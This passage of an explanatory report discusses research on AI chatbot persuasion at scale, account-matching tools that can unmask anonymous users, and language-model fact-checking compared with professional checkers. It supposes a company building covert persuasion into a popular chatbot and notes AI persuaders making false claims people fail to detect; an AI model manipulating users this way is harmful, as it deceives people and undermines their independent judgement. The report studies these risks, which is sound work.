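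People also have to choose to take part. The participants had signed up for paid studies, and the policy conversations in the 2026 work lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that much time. If 1% of an electorate had such a conversation and kept a shift of 1.9 points, average opinion would move by only 0.019 points.

That calculation assumes one conversation per person. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that built persuasion into a popular chatbot would already have an audience. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or whether people would learn to resist. Knowing that a machine wrote a message may not protect people, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

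### Tools for people who check

Fast search and comparison can also help people who investigate wrongdoing. A journalist could use account matching to find out who runs a network of fake accounts, and a detective could use it to trace a fraudster. But Lermen and colleagues warn that a government could use the same method to expose a journalist or an activist. None of these experiments tested the tools in journalism or police work, so we can't tell from them which use would matter more.

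The evidence on checking claims is better. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. In a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is close but still allows mistakes on individual claims. At ten minutes a claim, one person would need nearly 40 years of full-time work to check the full set.

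People could use help checking claims during a conversation, because they are poor at noticing false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied. The experiments did not include a checking tool, so it is unknown whether people would use one or whether it would weaken the effect of false claims.
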